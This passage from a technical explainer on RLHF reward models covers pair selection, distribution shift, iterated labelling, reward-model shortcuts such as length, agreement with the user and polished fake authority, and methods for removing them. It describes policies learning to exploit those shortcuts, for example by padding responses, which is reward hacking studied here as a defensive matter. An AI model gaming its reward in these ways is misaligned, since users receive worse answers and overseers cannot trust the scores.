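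| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by their average scores because the scores have no shared zero point. The gaps between responses' scores are more informative, and by that measure HelpSteer3 looks easiest for the reward model to judge.

HelpSteer3 turned out to be hard in training because its instructions are broader and more complex, and the reward model could not evaluate the policy's responses to them consistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. One possible reason is that the dataset's preferred and rejected responses differed in obvious ways, whereas the already well-trained policy produced responses that were closer in quality. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Whatever the reason, a wide gap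 between a dataset's preferred and rejected responses doesn't guarantee that a reward model can rank the policy's own responses.

Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, most visibly coding and instruction following, so the team adopted the filtered set. It is odd that the filter helped, because it removes examples with broken responses, and training used only the prompts, not the dataset's responses or labels. Either the prompts paired with broken responses were themselves harmful, or the two runs differed for another reason. The paper gives no figures for the failed runs and reports no training result for the Arena prompts, so it doesn't establish that HH-RLHF was the best of the three.

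The team also excluded prompts with intricate constraints and prompts for agents that use tools, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met all the requirements. Earlier stages had already trained those abilities with other rewards. The final run used the 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts and a length penalty. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

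So the policy improved on hard requests after training on simple conversations that the reward model could score. This supports choosing prompts the reward model can score, even when they look less like the eventual use. However, responses to the excluded prompts may not improve, and a project without Rufus-Air's earlier stages would need another reward for them.

### Choosing pairs

Developers usually have several responses to each prompt but send only some pairs to labellers. A study by He and colleagues compared ways of choosing both the prompts and the response pairs. A language model scored responses from 0 to 9. As in their test of labelling instructions, the team then trained the policy directly on the selected pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model.

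To select prompts, the researchers collected responses from five language models and calculated the variance of the scores for each prompt. Scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 have a variance of 0.56, while 2, 5, 8, 9 and 9 have a variance of 7.44. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 gave the best results. The researchers think these prompts teach fine distinctions, whereas prompts with widely spread scores mostly teach the policy to avoid obvious errors.

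| Choice | Best setting | Advantage in average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Low variance | 2.2 points over prompts that language models tagged as high quality |
| Gap between the two scores | 2 or 3 | 1.3 points over a gap of 1, and 5.4 over a gap of 4 or more |
| Score of the preferred response | 8 or 9 | 9.4 points over a score of 6 or less |
| Source of the responses | One from the policy, one from another model | 2.6 points over two from the policy, and 1.4 over two from other models |

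Including multi-turn conversations improved results slightly on the second turn of one benchmark, but not elsewhere. The main findings held when the team repeated key experiments with a different set of prompts and a different language model as labeller.

When the preferred response always came from the policy and the rejected one always came from another model, the average on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4. With the roles reversed, it fell to 15.9, below the 16.9 that the policy scored before preference training. He and colleagues suggest that the policy learned superficial signs of which model wrote a response, and that when the roles were reversed, DPO kept lowering the probability of the policy's own text.

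The second explanation is specific to DPO, but a reward model could also learn to recognise which model wrote a response. Suppose a developer always compares a new model's responses with an old model's, and labellers prefer the new ones 90% of the time. A reward model that only detects the new model's style will be right on 90% of those pairs but useless for choosing between two responses from the new model. An auditor can check for this by measuring how well the name of the source model alone predicts the label.

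The advice to use only good, closely matched responses is less safe for reward models than for DPO. DPO uses comparisons only to adjust the policy. A reward model also has to score whatever the policy writes next, including terrible responses, and it can't learn how low to score them from pairs where both responses are good. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that narrow coverage hurts DPO because DPO fits only the given pairs, whereas RLHF can use the policy's own new responses. RLHF has that advantage only if the reward model generalises to those new responses. Where labellers' values conflict, the choice of responses to compare can also change which of two responses ranks higher, because Borda count depends on which other responses the developer included.

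### When the policy leaves the labelled region

As the policy's responses change during training, the reward model's errors tend to occur on responses it scores highly. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes this to the comparisons, which come from the starting model. That model's responses mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the quality the policy is meant to reach.

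Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's responses doesn't necessarily fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that no reward model can reproduce human preferences perfectly, so fitting one means accepting errors in some places to avoid them in others. With unlimited data from the starting model, the fit reaches the best compromise for that model's responses, which is usually not the best compromise for a later policy's.

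Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length. The starting model writes between 50 and 200 words, and readers prefer the longer responses because they are more complete. The reward model correctly learns that longer is better. Training then leads the policy to write between 500 and 1,000 words, where readers prefer the shorter responses. The reward model now ranks most pairs backwards, and a million more comparisons of short responses would only reinforce what it learned.

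Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift by reweighting the old comparisons. If π₀ is the starting model and π the current policy, each comparison's loss is multiplied by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

The chance that a labeller prefers y_w depends on the texts, not on which model produced them, so it is the same in the numerator and denominator and cancels. If the current policy is four times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred response and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison's weight is 12. If it is half as likely to write each, the weight is 0.25. Training therefore gives the most weight to old pairs that resemble what the policy writes now.

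The method needs no new labels. Refitting after every update would take too much computation, so the team refits only after a set number of updates. They report better final policies than standard PPO and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

The weakness of reweighting is that the weights can become extreme. If the policy makes each token of two 200-token responses 1% more likely, the weight on that comparison is 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54. A few comparisons can then dominate the fit, and the theoretical bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes them less extreme, but also makes the correction less complete. Reweighting also can't supply information that was never collected. In the invented case, it works only if the starting model wrote some responses of 500 words.

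### Rewards that fail to train a new policy

A policy can succeed even when its reward model is flawed. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues showed this with small control tasks in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained a policy and a reward model together, adding new comparisons of the policy's behaviour during training. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. Because they had written the true reward themselves, they could simulate the labels and measure how well each policy did.

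On one task, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the team varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each learned reward. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse.

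The likely reason is the mix of runs that the simulated labellers compared. With 8 million steps, the original policy became good quickly, so most comparisons were between two good runs. With 1 million, the comparisons covered bad, middling and good runs. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model fitted to mostly good runs gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts with bad ones.

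The other task had two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so few comparisons covered it, and the reward models sometimes scored parts of it higher than anywhere in the inner room. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. Averaging five reward models removed the failures in this task.

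These results don't carry over directly to language models. The tasks were tiny, the labels were simulated, and more practice did not noticeably worsen the problem in the grid tasks. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same mechanism causes failures in more complex settings. RLHF also starts from a model that already writes sensible text, so the policy needs less guidance about very bad responses.

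The nearest equivalent is a developer who takes a published reward model and trains a different policy against it. Malik and colleagues got poor results using their Llama-based reward models with a Tülu policy, yet Rufus-Air improved with a Qwen-based reward model and a policy from another family. Reuse can work, but a high benchmark score or success with an earlier policy isn't enough to rely on. A short training run with the new policy, checked by people, is a better test.

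### Collecting comparisons again

The direct remedy for a shift in responses is to collect comparisons between responses written by the current policy (on-policy data) and refit the reward model. Repeating this over several rounds is called iterated RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested it over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between them in place of labellers, and the team fitted a much smaller reward model to the choices. The larger model also supplied the gold reward.

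After one round, over-optimisation was severe, and the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. After four rounds, the gold reward stayed positive at that distance, though some over-optimisation remained. Most methods gained little after the third round.

The gains didn't come only from having more labels. In one version, the reward model learned from only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, and it still avoided the collapse. Using all the comparisons from every round worked best, and using a sample of 1,000 from all rounds fell in between. Keeping every comparison makes each refit slower, but the old ones preserve examples of poor responses. That fits McKinney and colleagues' finding that comparing only good behaviour can leave gaps in a reward model.

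The starting point for each new round of training also mattered, and going back to the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. If a policy had already over-optimised, continuing to train it usually failed to fix the problem, even with a better reward model. Restarting discards earlier training and so limits how far the policy can improve, but a developer who has found a serious reward error should probably accept that limit.

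The experiment used a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 to 160 million, and its simulated labels were free of human fatigue and shifting standards. Human labels are noisier, and later policies may make errors that people find harder to spot, so each round of human labelling could improve a reward model less.

The main evidence against relying on the policy's responses alone comes from He and colleagues. They found that pairs made entirely of the policy's responses did worse than pairs made entirely of other models' responses, and that mixed pairs did better than both. Their study used DPO and a single batch of data, so it didn't test whether fresh comparisons repair a reward model during training. Still, it suggests including some outside responses in each round so that labellers can see something better than the policy currently writes, provided that neither source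 always wins.

Another option is to look for comparisons where the reward model is weak. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues drew on more than 40 public sources. Over eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on pairs that people had labelled and searched the unverified data for similar pairs to label next. If the reward model gave the correct choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1−p), rounded up, or four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. This directs effort to known errors, but it can find only responses that are already published, so it will miss new tricks that the policy learns during training.

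Repeated human labelling is slow and expensive, and training may have to wait for it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that comparing responses closer to the policy's own can reduce the error that arises when the policy's responses differ from those the reward model was trained on, but it derives no rule for how many labels to collect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends collecting labels and refitting every 2,000 training steps but does not test that interval, and the same number of steps can change one policy much more than another.

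A developer can instead use a small sample to decide whether to run a full round of labelling. If people compare 200 pairs of the current policy's responses at regular intervals, the reward model's measured accuracy will typically be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure. A fall from 72% to 60% would be clear enough to justify a full round, while a fall to 70% could easily be chance.

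## Fitting the reward model without teaching it shortcuts

The Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to use any feature that helps predict a labeller's choice, whether or not the labeller cared about it. The model can therefore learn shortcuts, such as rewarding length or flattery instead of quality.

Suppose every pair in a dataset contains one long response and one short one, and labellers choose the long one 65% of the time. A reward model that can detect only length has a single number to fit, the bonus b for a long response. The loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals the observed one:

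$$\sigma(b)=0.65 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b=\log\frac{0.65}{0.35}\approx 0.62$$

Perhaps the long responses won because they covered more of the question. But the reward model adds the 0.62 points for length whether or not a response covers more, so the policy can gain them by padding a short response with repetition. If the policy was equally likely to write the padded and unpadded versions before training, then after full optimisation at β = 0.1 it would write the padded one 99.8% of the time.

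Real reward models can detect much more than length. If a reward model could measure coverage perfectly, and coverage were the only reason long responses won, length would add nothing to its predictions and the length bonus would vanish. But a network can measure length far more easily than coverage, so some of the bonus tends to remain.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of long answers; Stack, which contains technical answers with users' votes; and RLCD, which contains synthetic conversations. To separate the effect of length from everything else, they sorted responses by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

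| Dataset | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain that remained at equal length | Correlation between length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 0.67 |

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. A simulated judge preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Any bias the judge has towards long responses doesn't fully explain this result, because when the team picked the longest of eight responses from the starting model, the judge preferred it only 48% of the time. The team suspects that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptively to reach the target.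 They accept that length can be a legitimate sign of an informative response.

The problem persists in later models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested a standard 2-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad responses. The model scored the better response higher in only 33.6% of hard pairs, where the worse response is longer and better formatted, compared with 76.4% of easy pairs, where style favours the better response. On the hard pairs, the correlation between length and score was 0.49.

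Reward models can also penalize length. Yang, Yang and colleagues found in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) that several reward models for mathematics gave longer solutions markedly lower scores. An auditor should therefore plot score against length for each kind of task and look for a slope in either direction.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) described response pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data by 23 features and fitted a regression to predict which response people had chosen. With the other features held equal, people somewhat favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, and they also favoured truthful ones.

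Agreement isn't always flattery, because users are often right. To account for this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did. The last column uses the arithmetic from the length example to give the bonus that a reward model would learn if it could detect only which response agreed more.

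| Dataset | Agreed more | Equally | Less | Implied bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

Much of this preference was reasonable. When the user made a valid factual claim, people more often preferred the more agreeable response in all three datasets, by margins of 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 percentage points. The datasets diverged when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable response.

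The three projects also differed in their participants and tasks. Anthropic's crowdworkers played users, Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The results give little support for the idea that people simply reward flattery. But a reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn to reward agreement with valid claims and then reward agreement with invalid ones too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the two kinds of claim separately and reweighting the data before training, though they did not fit a reward model to reweighted data.

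### Confident tone and professional polish

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated responses of varying assertiveness and asked people to judge them. People preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also influenced the errors they marked, so asking labellers to look for errors does not by itself remove the bias. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes a model more assertive.

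RewardHackBench, a newer benchmark introduced in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), tests whether reward models have the same weakness. It contains 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of flawed response. For 784 of the pairs, two New York lawyers drafted or revised questions and good responses on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each response to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students checked the pairs. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

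The team tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. The table groups the patterns into five categories and shows the share of pairs in which the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring models ranked the good response first.

| Category | What the flawed response does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Cites fake or unsupported authority | 55% | 90% |
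| Reasoning | Omits a required step or reverses a burden of proof | 66% | 89% |
| Sycophantic | Sides with the user too readily or drops needed caveats | 63% | 86% |
| Off-topic | Answers a related but different question | 47% | 92% |
| Style | Hides errors behind polished writing | 72% | 88% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but every model did poorly on at least one pattern. GRM-Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, ranked the good response first only 21% of the time when the flaw was a missing caveat, but 99% of the time on another pattern in the same category. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 79.9% overall, while a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 82.8%. In the professional pairs, the flawed responses averaged only 1% longer than the good ones, so a length bonus can't explain most of those failures.

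### Measuring what a reward model rewards

An auditor can estimate the bonus for each feature directly. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, a study at the AAAI conference, did this for a reward model fitted to Anthropic's 2022 data. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark every response in 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were wanted, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 were features that a model might learn by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. They then fitted

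$$r(x,y)=\alpha_x+\sum_k \beta_k f_k(x,y)+\text{error}$$

where each f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient β is the number of points that go with the feature when the others stay the same. The constant α for each prompt is needed because scores for different prompts have no common zero.

The team compared two versions of a 435-million-parameter reward model, one fitted with Anthropic's data and one without. Adding the data raised the coefficient on harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one on eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Fitting to human comparisons therefore reduced the model's use of eloquence as a shortcut but did not eliminate it.

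These coefficients are associations, and eloquent responses may also be better in ways the list leaves out. As a more direct test, the researchers rewrote responses in a more positive tone. The reward model's scores then often disagreed more with the human choices.

The reward model disagreed with 26% of the human labels in the original data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time when both versions of the reward model disagreed with it, compared with 86% when both agreed with it. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign of noisy labels. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could also share a bias, so people would need to reread a sample of the pairs where both versions disagreed with the label before correcting any labels.

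### Better pairs

Correcting wrong labels in the comparison data weakens shortcuts. If a labeller chose a long wrong answer over a short right one, reversing that label makes length a poorer predictor of which answer is preferred. To correct labels for Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues fitted one reward model to labels that people had verified and another to labels from language models that worked from human examples. They used the two models to filter millions of public pairs, and experimented with reversing the labels of the discarded pairs. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

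After eight rounds of an early version, a reward model fitted to the original pairs averaged 72.2 across several benchmarks. One fitted to the filtered pairs averaged 79.0, and adding the reversed pairs raised the average to 83.0. Filtering with language models and a reward model, but without human guidance, gave only 74.2. The benefit of human labelling also depended on how the labellers worked. In a separate test, labellers who had only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points, while those with the full checking procedure and its tools improved it by 3.2.

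The resulting model was much less sensitive to style. The main 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.5% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor of the same size. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against both reward models and averaged the policies' scores on four benchmarks of chat and instruction following.

| Starting model | After imitation training | After RL against the predecessor | After RL against Skywork-Reward-V2 |
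|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 31.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 45.9 | 52.3 |

Language models judge the responses in these benchmarks and may reward some of the same style, so the gains are better evidence of a more useful reward model than of one without shortcuts. In RewardHackBench, the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model ranked the good response first only 34% of the time on one pattern of fake authority.

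### Pairs that break the link

A developer who knows the shortcut can change the mix of pairs until the shortcut stops predicting the label. In the invented dataset, long responses win 65 of every 100 pairs. Discarding 30 of those wins leaves 35 wins each for long and short responses, and the length bonus falls to log(35/35), which is zero.

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing real data by length. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, balancing left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.62. Data augmentation, which adds artificial pairs, worked better. On WebGPT, it halved the correlation to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly, to 62.5%.

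RRM, a 2024 method, also uses augmentation. Yang and colleagues describe its aim as removing artefacts unrelated to the prompt. One way to do this is to pair a response to the prompt with a response to a different prompt. If the question is about tax, a short, relevant answer should rank above a long, polished essay about gardening, so the pair gives the reward model an example where length and polish favour the wrong response. Another way is to pad a response without adding information and label the original and padded versions a tie.

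Added examples can have modest effects when they make up a small part of the data. Liu, Bo and colleagues fine-tuned their eight reward models on a mixture with one RewardHackBench pair for every five ordinary pairs. Each model's accuracy on its weakest patterns rose, with gains ranging from 1.8 to 16.6 points and averaging 7.4. They did not train policies against the fine-tuned models.

### Separating length from quality

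A developer can also give length its own term in the reward model instead of changing the data. ODIN, a 2024 method that Yang and colleagues also describe, splits the final layer into a quality part and a length part. If the length part accounts for the 0.62 points in the invented dataset, training the policy on the quality part alone removes the incentive to pad. But if thorough responses also tend to be long, some of the reward for thoroughness can end up in the length part and be discarded with it.

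Explicit features can also make a shortcut easier to use. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The AUROC for predicting labels in Anthropic's data rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. This is a large gain, but it measures how well the models predict the labels, including any bias in them. The study did not train a policy. If length remained an input to the reward, a policy could raise its score by changing the length of its responses.

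A cruder option is to subtract from the reward for length while training the policy. Singhal and colleagues found that this shortened responses on the RLCD dataset from 94 tokens to 72, but their simulated judge preferred the resulting policy to one trained without the penalty only 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward.

### Bottlenecks and sparse factors

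Some methods try to remove shortcuts that nobody has listed. An information bottleneck limits how much the reward model can retain about each response, in the hope that it will keep what matters for the preference and lose incidental detail. InfoRM works this way. Yang and colleagues extended it in a method called CausalRM:

- The language model turns the prompt and response into a vector, and an encoder splits this into two parts.
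- The first part alone determines the reward, and a penalty limits how much information it can carry.
- A second scorer tries to predict the labels from the other part, while training adjusts the encoder to make it fail.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original vector from both parts, which stops the encoder from discarding information altogether.

This procedure does not identify length or flattery as irrelevant. If a shortcut predicts the labels, the preference loss favours keeping it in the first part, and the second scorer pushes it out of the other part. The method depends on a penalty strong enough to remove the shortcut.

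In one demanding test, researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. The phrase then appeared on the preferred response alone in about 64% of pairs and on the rejected one alone in about 4%, so a model that could detect nothing else would add log(64/4), or 2.8, to the reward of any response with the phrase. In the test data, each response had a 30% chance of carrying the phrase, whether it was preferred or rejected. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, InfoRM's by 4.0 and CausalRM's by 1.7.

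The team also trained policies on mathematics problems, where they could check the final answers. The table gives averages over two familiar problem sets, except for the last column, which covers five others.

| Reward model | Its accuracy on pairs | Policy's correct answers | Policy's correct answers, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
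| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM's reward diverged sharply from the share of correct answers during training. This could not be predicted from its accuracy on pairs, which was within two points of the standard model's. InfoRM did not fail in the same way on open-ended dialogue, where a language model rated the CausalRM policy better than the InfoRM policy 45.5% of the time and worse 16.9% of the time. CausalRM's margin over the policy from the standard reward model was wider, at 54.8% to 12.1%.

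Duan and colleagues' method, BNRM, represents each response as a list of non-negative factors and gives each factor one weight for the whole dataset. Training pushes most of the factors and weights towards zero, so a factor that often misranks pairs can drop out. The correlation between response length and score on RM-Bench's hard pairs fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

The results for policies trained with BNRM are less convincing. The paper's table gives average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the two starting models on eight benchmarks, but its individual scores imply gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. A trivia test and a reading test account for 7.0 of the 7.5 points. The trivia score rose from 33% to 72%, and preference training is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the policy may have learned to present its answers in a form the test accepts. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses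 and preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31%. That comparison doesn't show whether a policy trained with a standard reward model would have done as well.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A noise-aware loss reduces the large effect that a mistaken label has when it contradicts a confident score. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, and let ε be the chance that the label is the reverse of what the labeller really preferred. The loss becomes

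$$\text{loss}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

Suppose p is 0.05, so the label is very surprising. The standard loss pulls the scores towards the label with a force of 0.95. With ε at 0.1, the force is only 0.27, because the loss now accounts for the chance that the label is a mistake.

Many versions use one value of ε for the whole dataset. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates ε for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is, and how far apart their scores are. A pair with an estimate of 0.5 has no effect on training. Above 0.5, the method treats the label as probably reversed and can push the scores in the opposite direction.

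Xu and colleagues tested this in policies trained with DPO. After they reversed 40% of the labels in a public dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with their method ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO. Its win rate against the starting model was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for ordinary DPO. But they chose which labels to reverse using a formula of the same general form as the one their method fits. Without artificial reversals, the method raised a smaller model's ranking accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but left its win rate at about 67%.

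BNRM also beat the standard reward model by up to 16.7% when Duan and colleagues corrupted 40% of the training labels.

Allowing for random mistakes does not remove a bias that most labellers share, and it can strengthen the resulting shortcut. In the invented dataset, a loss with ε set at 0.1 treats the 65% win rate for long responses as a stronger preference weakened by random mistakes. Solving 0.8σ(b) + 0.1 = 0.65 gives a length bonus of 0.79, up from 0.62. If the 35% who chose the short response were the careful labellers, the loss has wrongly discounted their judgements.

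### Editing the final layer

Developers can also change a finished reward model without retraining it. The final layer of a standard reward model holds a list of weights w, and the score is the weighted sum of the numbers h that represent the prompt and response. HARVE, the method Liu, Bo and colleagues published with RewardHackBench, edits those weights.

Suppose h contains only two numbers, with weights of 1 and 0.5. A careful response with h = (1.0, 0.2) scores 1.1, and the same response without its caveats, with h = (0.8, 1.0), scores 1.3. If dropping caveats mainly raises the second number, we can set that number's weight to zero. The scores become 1.0 and 0.8, so the careful response now scores higher.

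HARVE finds the direction to remove from examples. For each pattern of flaw, it takes the training pairs in which the reward model scored the flawed response higher and averages the difference in h between the flawed and good responses. With several patterns, the averages span a small subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w$$

Setting α to 1 removes the part of w that lies in the subspace. The team chose a value between 1.1 and 2.5 for each reward model. Because these values exceed 1, the edits turned the bonus into a penalty.

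For each reward model, the researchers targeted the three or four professional patterns on which it did worst. They report an average gain of 21.1 points on those patterns, though their results table implies 24.0. Both figures are far above the 7.4-point gain from fine-tuning on added pairs. On the other patterns, five of the eight models improved and three lost between 0.4 and 1.9 points, although the researchers state that all eight improved. Changes in scores on RM-Bench's hard pairs ranged from −0.1 to +20.7 points. The researchers used RM-Bench when choosing α, so it isn't an independent check.

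The edits removed more than a general preference for long or elaborate writing. Removing only a general style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. HARVE requires access to the reward model's weights and internal numbers, and it doesn't apply to generative reward models. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited model. Such a policy might find other ways to score highly, or avoid a useful feature that the edited model now penalizes.

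### Shortcuts that sometimes carry quality

Most of these remedies require the developer to name the shortcut or supply examples of it. Length balancing and ODIN deal with length, and HARVE deals with flaws that appear in its pairs. Bottlenecks and sparse factors don't require this, but like an ensemble of reward models, they learn from the same labels that rewarded the shortcut. People who recheck the labels may notice an unnamed shortcut, unless they share the preference behind it.

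Removing a named shortcut entirely can also be a mistake. Suppose that in half of the invented pairs the longer response contains a step the reader needs, and labellers choose it 80% of the time. In the other half the extra text is padding, and they choose the longer response 50% of the time. Longer responses still win 65% of the time overall. The reward model should add 1.39 points for the needed step and nothing for padding. A flat length bonus of 0.62 rewards the step too little and the padding too much, while balancing the data by length gives no bonus for either. Training the reward model to distinguish the two cases requires pairs that separate them, such as a response with and without the step, and the same response with and without padding.

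## Testing the reward model before training against it

Developers usually test a finished reward model by measuring its held-out accuracy. They set some comparisons aside before fitting, then count how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%, and because labellers disagree, even an excellent reward model falls well short of 100%.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is worth measuring because a reward model that scores near 50% is useless. High accuracy is harder to interpret, since the held-out comparisons usually come from the same labellers, prompts and source models as the training data, and a shortcut that helped in training also helps on the test. Accuracy also ignores the size of the reward gap, so ranking a pair correctly by 0.01 points counts the same as ranking it correctly by 3, although the two gaps would affect a policy very differently.

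### Damage that accuracy misses

Wu measured how many training labels can be wrong before the errors show up in a reward model's accuracy. To do this, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's 2022 data and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and recorded their accuracy and their margin, the average amount by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one.

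The smaller model's margin halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 33%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, then dropped 17.4 points to chance at 50% corruption. With this many test pairs, luck alone typically moves measured accuracy by half a point, so a fall of 0.9 would worry few developers.

The Bradley–Terry loss partly explains why noisy labels shrink the reward margin. If labellers prefer one response 80% of the time, the margin is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Swapping 30% of the labels reduces the recorded share to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and the margin to 0.49. The better response still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change. The smaller margin is therefore partly a change of scale, which a developer can offset with a lower β.

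At 10% corruption, though, the reward model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two clean models fitted from different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the corruption may not explain all of the 11%. The scores also depended more on length, whose correlation with reward rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.29 at 30% corruption.

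Wu then swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Most of the signal survived when the swapped pairs were those with the widest margins, but swapping the pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. The smaller model then ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels, compared with 23% after the wide-margin swaps. This is surprising, because the loss gives a wrong label more weight when the pair is clear. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn mostly from close pairs. People are also least consistent on these pairs. But Wu reversed every close label, whereas labellers who were guessing would still get about half of them right.

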